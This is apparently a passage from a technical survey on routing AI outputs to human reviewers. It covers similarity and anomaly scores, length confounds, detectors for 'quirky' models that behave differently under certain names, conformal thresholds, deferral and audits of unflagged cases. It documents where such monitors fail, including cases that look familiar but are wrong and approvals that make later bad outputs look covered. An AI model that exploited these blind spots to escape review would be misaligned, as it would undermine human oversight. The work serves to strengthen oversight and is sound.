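Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References*, asked which machine translations from Pali, a classical language of Buddhist scripture, an expert should check first. Three language models each translated 15,493 passages. A panel of three stronger models, which could consult a published human translation, judged 3,000 of the 46,479 translations. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, judged 500.

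The 3,000 translations consisted of the 500 with the highest preliminary risk scores and 500 from each of five lower bands. Major errors appeared in 6.9% of this sample, but after weighting each band by its size, Metzger estimated a rate of 2.9% for the whole collection. A review team can use the same design so that experts don't have to read everything.

The table gives the estimated share of major errors that a reviewer would see after reading the top 20% by each score.

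| Score | Major errors caught |
|---|---|
| Source novelty and disagreement, combined | 60.6% |
| Source novelty: rare words, few stock phrases, few similar passages | 48.7% |
| Disagreement with the other two models' translations | 40.9% |
| Distance between source and translation in an outside model's embeddings | 36.5% |
| Unusual length | 25.9% |
| Random choice | 20% |

Unfamiliar passages contained more errors, and novelty predicted errors much better than length did. But even with the combined score, 77% of the translations in the top fifth had no error. The combined score's advantage is probably a little smaller than it appears in the table, because Metzger chose its weights using the same labels he tested it on. When Metzger chose the weights on some passages and tested them on others, the average fell to 54.9%. Novelty depends only on the source passage, so it can't show which of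 three translations of that passage is wrong.

Asking stronger models to rate each translation without showing them the human version worked much better. The 10% of translations with the worst ratings contained 81.6% of the major errors in the 3,000 judged translations. However, the three models that gave the ratings were also on the panel that defined the errors, which probably inflates the figure. The ratings were still the best signal when checked against Metzger's own verdicts.

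The study supports the idea that unfamiliar inputs deserve more review, but it doesn't test a model's own measure of similarity, because none of these scores came from the internals of the translating models. It also didn't remove a topic or compare experts with ordinary reviewers.

### Matching the lengths

A score can do well on a test just because it tracks something trivial, such as text length. Saghir checked for this by grouping texts with similar numbers of tokens and drawing equal numbers of normal and anomalous texts from each group. The table gives AUROC before and after this matching for a language model with 0.6 billion parameters.

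| Score | Spam, all | Spam, matched | Jailbreaks, all | Jailbreaks, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of token vectors, and their drift between layers | 0.919 | 0.530 | 0.836 | 0.455 |
| Distance from normal texts, adjusted using related examples | 0.890 | 0.828 | 0.839 | 0.626 |
| How much the distance varies from layer to layer | 0.528 | 0.805 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| Distance based on nine layer-to-layer features | 0.828 | 0.848 | 0.765 | 0.850 |

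The score that looked best on spam before matching was the worst after matching, and barely better than chance, so anyone who compared only the unmatched figures would have chosen the wrong detector.

Matching discards data, and the analysis of the nine-feature distance could keep only 30% of the spam data. The matched results also apply only to lengths found in both groups. If long inputs do contain more errors, length is a legitimate reason to review them, but a team can measure length without a model's internals. Matching helps show what the score adds beyond length.

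### When the ranking runs backwards

Matching did not remove the reversed rankings described earlier. For hateful tweets, the nine features contained useful information, since a classifier trained on labelled examples did better than chance with them. But the rule "far from normal means suspicious" tended to rank hateful tweets as less suspicious than other tweets.

Saghir measured how much of a group's average squared distance from the normal texts came from the position of its centre and how much came from its spread. The table shows how much larger or smaller each part was for the anomalous group.

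| Anomalous texts | Centre | Spread | Total | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets | +0.38 | −2.08 | −1.69 | 0.444 |
| Toxic chats | +0.73 | −2.44 | −1.70 | 0.457 |
| Jailbreaks | +4.06 | −1.08 | +2.99 | 0.657 |
| Spam | +5.09 | +4.34 | +9.42 | 0.742 |

All four groups had centres farther from the reference than the centre of the ordinary texts, but the hateful and toxic texts were so tightly clustered that they were still closer on average. To check that spread affects the ranking, Saghir moved the anomalous points away from or towards their centre until they were as spread out as the ordinary texts. The AUROC rose to 0.545 for hateful tweets and 0.572 for toxic chats, but fell to 0.636 for spam. This adjustment explains the problem but can't be used to fix it, because it needs a label for every point.

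The reversal appeared again, but only slightly, on a separate collection of toxic comments, where the AUROC was 0.467. Of the ten earlier sets of results without a clear reversal, five were clearly above chance, with AUROCs from 0.566 to 0.792, and five were inconclusive. All the models had at most 4 billion parameters, so nobody knows how often larger models behave this way.

A fair test requires deciding in advance whether high or low scores mark the inputs that need review. Anyone who sees an AUROC of 0.444 and reverses the score to get 0.556 has used the test labels to build the detector and needs new data to test it.

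### The "quirky" models

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports a test that resembles checking a model on easy cases and then deploying it on hard ones. The test used the two characters from the arithmetic experiment described earlier. The models learned to answer correctly when a prompt named someone like Alice and to follow an unreliable rule when it named someone like Bob.

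The trusted set contained only easy questions with Alice-like names. The test set contained hard questions with new Alice-like and Bob-like names, and the detector had to rank Bob's cases above Alice's. EleutherAI, the research group behind the work, had reported an average AUROC of 0.95 on an earlier version in which every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could succeed by detecting a single word. With more names, the scores were lower on most tasks, often by a lot.

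The table gives the average AUROC over all the detectors, and the best result for any of them, on two models of similar size.

| Task | Mistral 7B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (range over five tasks) | 0.864 to 0.962 | 0.890 to 0.971 | 0.976 to 1.000 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.952 | 0.583 |
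| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.957 | 0.558 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.642 | 0.572 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.741 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. Most detectors did well on arithmetic. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also used addition to test influence scores, which makes their perfect result less impressive. The "best" columns also overstate how well a detector would do in practice, because someone choosing one would not know in advance which would perform best.

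Some of the low scores have explanations other than poor detectors. Llama never learned to treat the two characters differently on the hard questions about hemispheres, implication and science, so there was nothing to detect. In the science questions, nearly all the easy answers were "true" and nearly all the hard ones were "false". But Llama did learn to treat the characters differently on the questions about city populations and sentiment, and the detectors still did badly on them.

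Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so we can test whether a score detects unusual processing or only errors. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.828 when the two characters gave the same answer and 0.790 when they disagreed. The score therefore detected that the model was working differently, but it did no better when this made the answer wrong.

EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* attributes the results mostly to the distance between the average representations of Alice's and Bob's cases, relative to their overall variance. This distance was smaller in Llama than in Mistral. A developer can't measure it in advance without knowing which cases are Bob's, and the separation in the models' outputs explained only about 9% of its variation. The team concluded that a model can develop important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect, and gave the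 work lower priority.

### When the model treats a new case as familiar

The main objection to model-induced similarity is that the score comes from the same model whose behaviour is in doubt, and Llama's results on city populations point to this problem. If the model wrongly treats a new case like one that evaluators approved, it may represent the two similarly and use the same parameters for both, which would make the new case look as if it had already been checked. Feature collapse is one way this can happen.

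Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from images of those three classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, because training had not required the network to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats.

The representation often does contain the difference, but it is hard to find. When Li and colleagues used unfamiliar images to choose which directions in the representation to keep, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others. How well a formula fits the reference data also doesn't predict how well it detects unfamiliar images. As Li and colleagues replaced the measured covariance matrix with one that treats every direction alike, the fit to familiar images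 got worse and detection got better.

Li and colleagues conclude that these detectors test for the wrong thing. Distance-based methods test whether an input's features are far from those seen in training, and confidence-based methods test whether the model is unsure which label to assign. Neither tests whether the input comes from a different distribution. For example, a classifier can be unsure how to label a familiar photograph just because the photograph contains several objects.

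Much of this criticism can be true without being a problem for a review system, which only has to detect whether the model handles an input like a checked case, wherever the input came from. Feature distance measures that more directly than it measures origin. For example, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another gave confident answers on more than 95% of the items from a second dataset that poses the same task. This is a failure of OOD detection, but if the answers were right, the items didn't need review. The dogs do need review, because the network wrongly handles them like cats, and checking more cats would not reveal the error.

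An older study of self-driving cars shows how this can happen even when the model recognises everything in view. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) starts from two real incidents in which Tesla cars reacted to unlit traffic lights carried on a truck and to a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. The cars had correctly detected a traffic light and a stop sign, and only the combination with a truck or a billboard was new.

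The researchers recreated such scenes in a simulator and compared three monitors. For the first, they gave an early OpenAI language model a text description of the scene and asked it whether anything might confuse the car. The other two were Mahalanobis distance and SCOD, which estimates the vision model's uncertainty from the curvature of its predictions. The table shows the share of anomalies each monitor found and how often it raised a false alarm.

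| Monitor | Stop sign on a billboard | Traffic light on a truck | Strange object, such as an elephant | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 94% | 84% | 100% | 22% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 31% | 47% | 67% | 21% |
| SCOD | 13% | 63% | 7% | 7% |

Mahalanobis distance did best on strange objects, which look different, and worst on the billboards, which are made of ordinary parts. Today's models are far more capable than those in this study, but the same gap could appear in a checked set. For example, evaluators might have approved many refunds and many honest reports of failed searches but never seen a refund that failed. A team can test for this by removing the failed refunds from the checked set while keeping the successful refunds and the other failures.

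### Close to good examples is not the same as good

A new case's closeness to approved cases can also mislead when the model does represent the difference between them. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, tested averaging the embeddings of responses known to be safe and trusting new responses close to that average. The test compared safe and unsafe responses to the same prompts, so they could not be told apart by topic.

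With four embedding models, the rule had an AUROC between 0.457 and 0.545 on two human-labelled datasets. On a third dataset, labelled by language models, its AUROC fell to between 0.358 and 0.405, so unsafe responses tended to be closer to the safe average than safe ones were. Response length distinguished unsafe from safe responses better than the rule did in every test on two of the three datasets.

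For example, suppose all embeddings have length 1, the safe ones average (0.6, 0.2) and the unsafe ones average (0.8, 0). Along the direction of the safe average, safe responses score 0.63 on average and unsafe ones score 0.76. The unsafe average is longer because the unsafe vectors point in more similar directions, so the tighter group again looks closer to the safe average than it should.

Subtracting the unsafe average from the safe one gives a direction that separates the two groups. In the example, safe responses then score −0.08 and unsafe ones −0.16. Using this direction raised the AUROC on the human-labelled data to between 0.588 and 0.738. The embeddings already contained the information, but the method needed examples of unsafe responses to extract it. Between 80 and 634 labelled examples were enough to get most of the benefit.

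Kadadekar limits the finding to similarity with a single average and does not extend it to Mahalanobis distance or other methods that model the spread of the data. For a checked set, the finding is a reason to keep the cases that reviewers judged bad and use them in the score, though this mainly helps with failures like those already on record. For example, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then recognised bottles and cans as "anything else", but not hamsters or mice.

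A study of reward models, which predict how people would rate a response, suggests that distance and uncertainty can even move in opposite directions. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a language model, each under stronger pressure than the last to stay close to the original. They then trained each version further to earn high scores from three reward models. The table shows how much the three reward models' scores for the same response differed on average, and how much the scores overstated real performance on maths problems.

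| Pressure to stay close | Disagreement between reward models | Accumulated overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| Medium | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| High | 2.09 | 145.8 |

Responses from the more conservative versions were closer to the reward models' training data, so a distance score would have rated them as safer. The evidence is weak, however, because three values fall into a predicted order by chance one time in six, and parts of the paper's explanation contradict its measurements by describing the responses as far from the training data. The study is a reason to track disagreement alongside distance, but not to expect the two to conflict.

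### Three possible remedies

Similarity can also be measured with a different model, which may not share the blind spot. But an outside model has its own blind spots, and its embeddings don't show how the model under review handles an input. The results are also modest. In Metzger's test, distance in an outside model's embeddings caught 36.5% of major errors, fewer than a count of rare words and phrases did, and two of the four embedding models that Kadadekar tested were standard sentence encoders. Outside models did better when they judged the content, as with the stronger models on the Pali translations and the language model on the driving scenes. A second model is therefore probably more useful for judging content than for measuring distance.

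Another remedy is to combine several measures, which helps only if they fail on different inputs. Johnston and colleagues found that detectors based on the same internal activations tended to do well or badly on the same tasks and layers. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of a nearest-neighbour method and at 0.99 with that of a count of new sparse-autoencoder features. The correlation was only 0.60 with a method based on attribution, which estimates how the answer would change if part of the model's activity were replaced by its average. Even so, adding attribution to activations didn't help in EleutherAI's tests, where Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.871 with activations alone and 0.850 with both.

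Combinations of measures that draw on different information have a better record. Metzger's combined score used the source text and the disagreement between translations, and it beat scores based on either alone. In the driving study, SCOD found 80% of the vision system's own mistakes and the language model found 9%, at similar false alarm rates, but the language model was far better at spotting odd scenes. A team could pair a distance score with a stronger model's judgement, then use the removal test to see whether the pair finds more errors than either alone for the same number of reviews.

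Neither remedy guarantees that a hidden case will reach a person. A random audit gives every input the same chance of review, however familiar it looks to the model. But it can easily miss rare failures, so the rarer the failures the team wants to find, the more inputs it has to audit.

Random audits also measure how many errors a score misses. The fifth of the Pali translations ranked least risky by Metzger's preliminary score had a major error rate of only 1.8%. But that fifth contained more than 9,000 translations, so it had about 167 major errors, or 12% of the total. Metzger could estimate this only because the judges had also read 500 translations that the score had not flagged.

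## Setting the threshold and sending cases to reviewers

A similarity score only ranks inputs. From here on, a high score means that an input is far from the checked set. Someone still has to decide how high a score must be before a person reads the output, and who that person should be.

### Three ways to set the threshold

A team can set the threshold using a false positive rate, a review budget or a comparison of costs. To use a false positive rate, the team holds out some checked cases with good outputs, scores them against the rest of the checked set, and picks the threshold that flags, say, 1% of them. Feng and colleagues set the thresholds in MOOD in a similar way. This method predicts how many ordinary cases reviewers will read, but it doesn't account for how many they have time to read.

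A fixed review budget sets the threshold by how much reviewers can read. If they can read 1,000 outputs a day, the system sends them the 1,000 with the highest scores. A system that must decide before each reply goes out can use the previous day's cutoff. But the threshold changes with the traffic. On a quiet day, reviewers spend their time on ordinary cases. If thousands of users start making a new kind of request on the same day, most of those requests go unread, so a sudden rise in the cutoff should trigger an alert.

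The third method compares the cost of a review with the harm it is likely to prevent. Let p be the probability that an output is bad, c the share of bad outputs that a reviewer catches, L the loss when a bad output reaches a user, and R the cost of a review. If wrongly rejecting a good output costs little, a review pays for itself when

$$p\,c\,L > R$$

Suppose a review costs $5 and a bad output costs $1,000. A reviewer who catches every error should then read any output with more than a 0.5% chance of being bad. If the reviewer catches only 44% of errors, like the experts in *EduPanel*, the threshold rises to about 1.1%.

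The team has to estimate p, the probability that an output is bad, because the score is only a distance. It can group judged cases into bands with similar scores and measure the share of bad outputs in each band. The estimate is weakest for the highest scores, because few judged cases lie that far from the checked set.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration gives the first method a guarantee that holds even for small samples. The team scores n held-out cases, and the p-value of a new input x is

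$$p(x)=\frac{1+\text{number of held-out cases that score at least as high as }x}{n+1}$$

The system flags an input if its p-value is at most a threshold α, such as 1%. If four of 500 held-out cases score at least as high as the input, its p-value is (4 + 1)/(500 + 1), or just under 1%, so the system flags it. With fewer than 99 held-out cases, the p-value would always exceed 1%, so the system could never flag anything at that threshold.

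The guarantee requires the new input and the held-out cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Random draws from the same source meet this condition. The new input is then equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the ranking, so the chance of a false flag is at most α, however good or bad the score is. *ConfHit* (2026) notes that the score must also be independent of the held-out cases. If the held-out cases were still in the checked set, each would be at distance zero from itself, and almost every new input would look unusual by comparison.

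The 1% false positive rate is an average over all the samples a team might have held out. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) call this a relatively weak guarantee in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. With 500 held-out cases, the actual false positive rate has a 95% chance of lying between about 0.3% and 2.0%. At a million cases a day, that range means about 3,000 to 20,000 false flags a day. Bates and colleagues also derive p-values that are valid for the particular sample a team has, and a bound on the false positive rate that holds for all thresholds at once, so a team can look at the bound before choosing its threshold.

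The guarantee doesn't cover inputs that differ from the held-out cases, which are the inputs the detector is supposed to find. It doesn't limit how many unfamiliar failures the detector misses, or how many false alarms it raises on harmless unfamiliar inputs, such as the Swahili conversations in MOOD.

Conformal prediction, a related method that produces a set of possible answers, has the same weakness. The set contains the right answer with a chosen probability only if the data are exchangeable. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a case study from the COVID-19 pandemic with a target probability of 90%. On familiar validation data, the sets contained the right answer 83.6% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the task. On later test data, the range was 12% to 100%. Standard tests detected a shift in every task, so they couldn't show in which tasks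 the guarantee had failed. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) proves that the data can change drastically while the p-values look exactly as they did before.

The repairs need data from the new conditions. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that reweighting the calibration cases, which is one repair, requires either knowing both distributions or having a sample from the new one. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) suggests collecting a new representative set for each setting and recalibrating. It also warns that the guarantee can break when the frequencies of the correct labels change. A review team should therefore calibrate on a random sample of recent traffic that people have judged, and not on evaluation prompts, which were never exchangeable with real requests.

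### The arithmetic of rare errors

When errors are rare, most flagged cases are false alarms even if the false positive rate is low. As an illustration, suppose a system handles 1,000,000 cases a day and 0.1% of its outputs are bad. A similarity score flags 45% of the bad outputs and 1% of the good ones. A second, more resource-intensive check then keeps 80% of the bad outputs it receives and 10% of the good ones.

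| Stage | Bad outputs | Good outputs | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the similarity score | 450 | 9,990 | 4.3% |
| Kept by the second check | 360 | 999 | 26.5% |

At five minutes per case, reading everything the similarity score flags would take 870 hours a day, or about 109 people working eight-hour shifts. Reading only the cases left after the second check would take 113 hours, or about 14 people. Reviewers would find one or two bad outputs if they read the same number of randomly chosen cases.

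The second check could be a stronger language model or an influence score. For Llama 3.1 8B, computing influence scores for the 10,440 flagged cases would take about three H100 chips, compared with 300 for all the traffic. Nobody has measured whether an influence score would keep 80% of the bad cases and only 10% of the good ones.

The similarity score misses 550 of the day's bad outputs, and the second check discards another 90. If the reviewers catch 44% of the remaining 360, they stop about 158, so roughly 84% of the bad outputs still reach users. In this example, improving the reviewers' catch rate from 44% to 80% would stop 130 more, while a perfect second check would stop only 40 more.

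A stage that can only drop cases always lowers recall. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) avoids this in an audit of 610 AI-generated outputs that had passed an automatic comparison of numbers. Five further automatic checks flagged outputs for review but never decided whether an output was valid. Two engineers judged the flagged outputs independently, further reviewers tried to refute their findings, and the review also covered every unflagged output. Such full coverage is feasible for 610 outputs, but with a million a day, reviewers can read only a sample of the unflagged ones.

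### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Xu and colleagues tested routing with the SNGP reward model described earlier. They built it on Llama 3.1 8B and trained it on 6,766 comparisons in which people had chosen between two replies. If a new comparison was so unlike these that the model's uncertainty exceeded a threshold, the system sent it to DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, for a decision. Because the reference set consists of human judgements, this experiment is unusually close to a review system with a checked set.

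The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with known answers. The last column shows accuracy when the system sent the same number of comparisons to the judge but chose them at random.

| Share sent to the judge | Most uncertain sent | Random choice sent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
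| 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |

Uncertainty routing sent 42.5% of the comparisons to the judge and gained 4.3 of the 5 percentage points available from using the judge every time. Random routing gained 1.8. The judge took longer on the uncertain comparisons, but uncertainty routing still did better in about the same time, reaching 90.6% in 540 seconds while random routing reached 89.1% in 541.

On the safety comparisons, random routing did better, at 91.6% against 90.0% when 42.5% of all comparisons went to the judge. The judge was only slightly more accurate than the reward model there (91.1% against 89.4%), so consulting it could add little. Random routing also beat the judge's own accuracy, which suggests that luck played a part. Still, a team that cares mainly about safety failures can't assume that an overall gain applies to safety comparisons.

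RM-Bench is harder because its replies vary in style in ways that mislead reward models. Sending 44.1% of comparisons to the judge, selected by uncertainty, raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%. Selecting comparisons at random gave 77.1%, and using the judge alone gave 88.1%. On the hardest comparisons, the reward model alone was right 44.9% of the time, which is below chance, and uncertainty routing raised this to 65.3%.

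When Xu and colleagues used the combined system to train a language model, the benefits were smaller. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, the trained model's win rate was 28.1% without the judge, 29.8% when the judge decided the most uncertain 18.3% of comparisons, and 28.5% when it decided a random 17.5%. On MT-Bench, which is scored out of ten, the best random setting tied with the best uncertainty setting at 7.71.

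The reviewer in all these tests was a model. Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain cases to people but didn't test this. People may not do as well as DeepSeek-R1 did, since a case that is unfamiliar to the model may also be unfamiliar to the reviewers.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four other ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, including ensembles and one that applies a formula much like SNGP's to fixed representations. None was best in every setting. The size of the underlying model and its earlier training mattered most, and methods that relied on fixed representations improved greatly when those came from a model already trained to predict preferences. The comparison left out SNGP and didn't test routing, but it suggests that a team should choose its representations carefully before comparing uncertainty formulas.

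### When to defer, and to whom

Selective prediction is the practice of letting a model answer some cases and abstain on the rest. Its designers measure coverage, the share of cases answered, and the error rate among them. This treats every abstention alike, whoever handles the case next. Learning to defer also takes the reviewer's ability into account. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, state the optimal rule for classification, which is to send a case x to the expert if

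$$P(\text{expert is right}\mid x)\ \ge\ P(\text{model is right}\mid x)$$

Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right about an unusual insurance claim, a general reviewer 55% and a specialist 85%. A rule based only on the model's confidence would send the claim to whoever was free, and a general reviewer would be more likely than the model to get it wrong. For another claim, the model might have a 90% chance of being right and the general reviewer 97%. Sending that claim for review makes sense even though the model is confident, provided the gain in accuracy is worth the reviewer's time.

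De, Okati and colleagues (2019), in *Regression Under Human Assistance*, built an early system that sends a fixed number of cases to people. It estimates the human error on each case and fits the model only to the rest. Finding the best division is computationally intractable in general, but choosing cases one at a time gives a result with a guaranteed limit on how far it falls short of the best. In tests on medical diagnosis and content moderation, the system sent people the cases on which the model would have made the largest errors.

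A reviewer's average accuracy isn't enough to decide who should get a case. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) built three simulated experts from real people's image labels. Their average accuracies were almost equal, at 43% to 45%, but a system that learned which expert suited which image got substantially more accurate answers than one that chose experts at random.

A large distance from the checked set shows that nobody has judged a similar case, but it doesn't show what a reviewer would need to judge this one. The next step should depend on what is missing, because adding another reader with the same log and the same training may not help.

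| What makes the case hard to judge | What to do |
|---|---|
| The log leaves out the evidence, such as whether a refund reached the database | Fetch the record, then send the case to an ordinary reviewer |
| The evidence is there, but judging it takes expertise | Send it to a specialist |
| The case is new but easy to judge | Send it to any reliable reviewer |
| Nobody can judge it in time, and the action can't be undone | Hold the action, or have the assistant decline |

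Abstaining on hard inputs may reduce risk, but it also removes the model's responses to those inputs from training, which AISI lists as an open problem. A checked set would also never grow to cover the requests the assistant refuses. A developer could generate the withheld replies in an environment where they can do no harm and have specialists judge them later.

### Spending a fixed budget

Adding an unfamiliar case to a full review queue pushes another case out, so a new score is useful only if the cases it adds contain more errors than the cases it removes. *PAIRAUDIT* (Tao and Jiang, 2026) tested this with detectors that label network traffic as an attack or as harmless. Reviewers could read 10% of the cases, and the existing queue contained the detectors' least confident predictions. Some attacks were new to the detectors, which often labelled them harmless with high confidence, so this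 queue missed them.

The PairAudit method links traffic records that share features such as an endpoint, then looks for predictions that form an unusual pattern with the predictions for linked records.

1. Propose replacing up to a third of the queue with these unusual cases.
2. Match each proposed case with one it would replace, and have reviewers judge both cases in a few randomly chosen pairs.
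3. Adopt the remaining replacements if the results give at least a 95% probability that they will correct more errors. Reject them if the probability is below 5%, and otherwise test more pairs.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on the winning queue. The cases judged in the test count towards the budget.

The table gives the average number of errors that reviewers corrected. Trust Score ranks predictions by their distances to reference examples, so it is the method most like the similarity scores described earlier.

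| Unseen attack (dataset) | Least confident first | Trust Score | PairAudit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzers (UNSW) | 225 | 201 | 328 |
| Hulk (CICIDS) | 1,098 | 1,984 | 1,887 |
| RDOS (X-IIoTID) | 440 | 399 | 781 |
| XSS (TON) | 383 | 550 | 463 |

Trust Score was the best method on two datasets and worse than the existing queue on the other two. A team couldn't have known in advance which would happen, which is why it helps to test a new score on part of the budget first. The test used only 5% to 7% of the budget here. In a separate experiment with harmful proposed replacements, PairAudit rejected them after 66 verdicts and corrected 1,097 errors, compared with 1,120 if the original queue had been kept throughout and 863 if the replacements had been adopted untested.

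Tao and Jiang selected the tasks retrospectively, so gains elsewhere may be smaller. They also assumed that every review costs the same, and they used the datasets' own labels in place of reviewers' judgments, which assumes that reviewers never make mistakes.

### How much depends on the reviewers

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, make the reviewers' accuracy an explicit part of the calculation. If the system accepts a share c of outputs without review, a of those are right, and reviewers resolve a share h of the rest correctly, then the reliability of the whole system is

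$$R=c\,a+(1-c)\,h$$

Chatrath and colleagues applied this method to 16 AI agents that answered audit questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury after a scan. Each agent stated its confidence, and answers below a threshold would go to a clinician. No clinician took part in the study, and the calculation assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. The researchers used 375 cases to choose the threshold that needed the fewest reviews to reach a target, then tested the same threshold on another 375. An agent qualified if they could be 95% confident that its reliability was at least 76%.

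| Agent | Accuracy alone | Share reviewed | Estimated reliability | Lowest reviewer accuracy needed to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 76.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | Cannot qualify |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more reviews because its stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. If reviewers were right only 70% of the time, Sonnet 5 would still qualify but GPT-5.4 would not. GPT-5.6-Luna would fail if reviewers were even slightly worse than assumed.

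Under this assumption, if reviewers are right 90% of the time, none of these systems can exceed 90% reliability, however many cases are reviewed. In practice, h may also fall as the threshold becomes more selective, because the remaining cases are harder. A similarity score could make this worse, since it is designed to pick cases unlike any that reviewers have judged before. A team should therefore measure h on the flagged cases.

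Two of the failures in the table come from how thresholds work. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five distinct confidence values, and no threshold between them met the target without sending every case to a person. GLM-5.2's estimate was above the target, but with so few reviews it depended almost entirely on the agent's measured accuracy, and 375 cases were too few to confirm it. When Chatrath and colleagues aimed exactly at the target, only 46% of thresholds qualified on new cases across a range of targets. Aiming five percentage points higher raised this to 95%.

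Reviewer accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. With the same drop in the worked example above, reviewers would wrongly reject about 283 of the 999 good outputs instead of about 172.

Mou and colleagues trained a system to track a reviewer's recent accuracy and send that reviewer fewer cases when accuracy drops. The system beat ordinary deferral on image, X-ray and hate speech tasks, but the reviewers were simulated. It can measure a reviewer's accuracy only on cases it sends to that reviewer, and only if someone verifies the answers. Mixing cases with known answers into the queue would provide this information at all hours.

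### Auditing what the score did not flag

Once a threshold is in place, people see mainly the cases above it, so they can miss mistakes below it. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) describes the same problem with automatic tests that decide which software changes need a live experiment. Changes that skip the experiment produce no experimental results, so the tests can become less accurate without anyone noticing. The paper proposes running experiments on a random fraction of these changes anyway. A review system can likewise send reviewers a random sample of unflagged cases.

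Such audits need to be large. If the true rate of bad outputs is q, the chance of finding none in 3,000 random cases is (1 − q)³⁰⁰⁰. This equals 5% when q is about 0.1%, so a clean audit of 3,000 cases is compatible with a rate of about 0.1%. In the worked example, that would mean up to 988 bad outputs a day among the 989,560 unflagged cases. The actual number is 550, and an audit of 3,000 cases would find none of them 19% of the time. Ruling out rates above 0.01% with the same 95% confidence takes about 30,000 clean cases.

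These figures assume that auditors recognise every bad output. If they catch only 44%, an audit of 3,000 cases that finds no bad outputs is still compatible with a bad-output rate of 0.23%. Auditors should therefore have more time and evidence than ordinary reviewers.

Audit plans designed for common problems don't carry over to rare ones. *Not in My Backyard* (2025) plans audits for an AI system that tracks attitudes to homelessness. Each cycle samples about 200 items, which yields about ten examples of a category that makes up 5% of posts. If the error rate were 0.1%, four out of five samples of 200 would contain no bad output. The paper's timetable is easier to reuse, with a new audit whenever the model, the prompt or the list of categories changes, and at least every quarter when the results feed public dashboards.

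Auditors can use some of their budget on cases they find suspicious. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives auditors wide discretion to choose cases by importance or novelty, but recommends selecting a portion at random, or at random within each part of the organisation, so they can track trends. A review team could also sample more heavily just below the threshold, provided it records each case's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

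### Returning verdicts to the checked set

The developer can add each reviewed case to the checked set, along with its verdict, the evidence and the reviewer's measured reliability. If the output was good, similar inputs will then score lower, and reviewers can spend their time elsewhere. Adding 20 Swahili conversations in this way removed most of the false alarms in MOOD. If the output was bad, the system should keep sending similar inputs to people until the developer fixes the problem. Xu and colleagues describe training the reward model on the judge's verdicts, a related step that they leave for future work.

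A wrong approval does lasting damage. In the earlier example of the airline agent's false refund, even if the score flags the first such refund, a hurried reviewer may approve it. Later ones then resemble an approved case, so the score is less likely to flag them.

If one approval is enough to make a group of cases look covered, a group of bad outputs is likely to look covered too. Suppose five reviewers each read one output from a group in which every output is bad, and each has a 44% chance of noticing. The chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.44⁵, or 98%. Even if each has a 90% chance of noticing, it is 41%. Weighting approvals by reliability helps, but it doesn't correct a mistake by a reviewer who is usually reliable.

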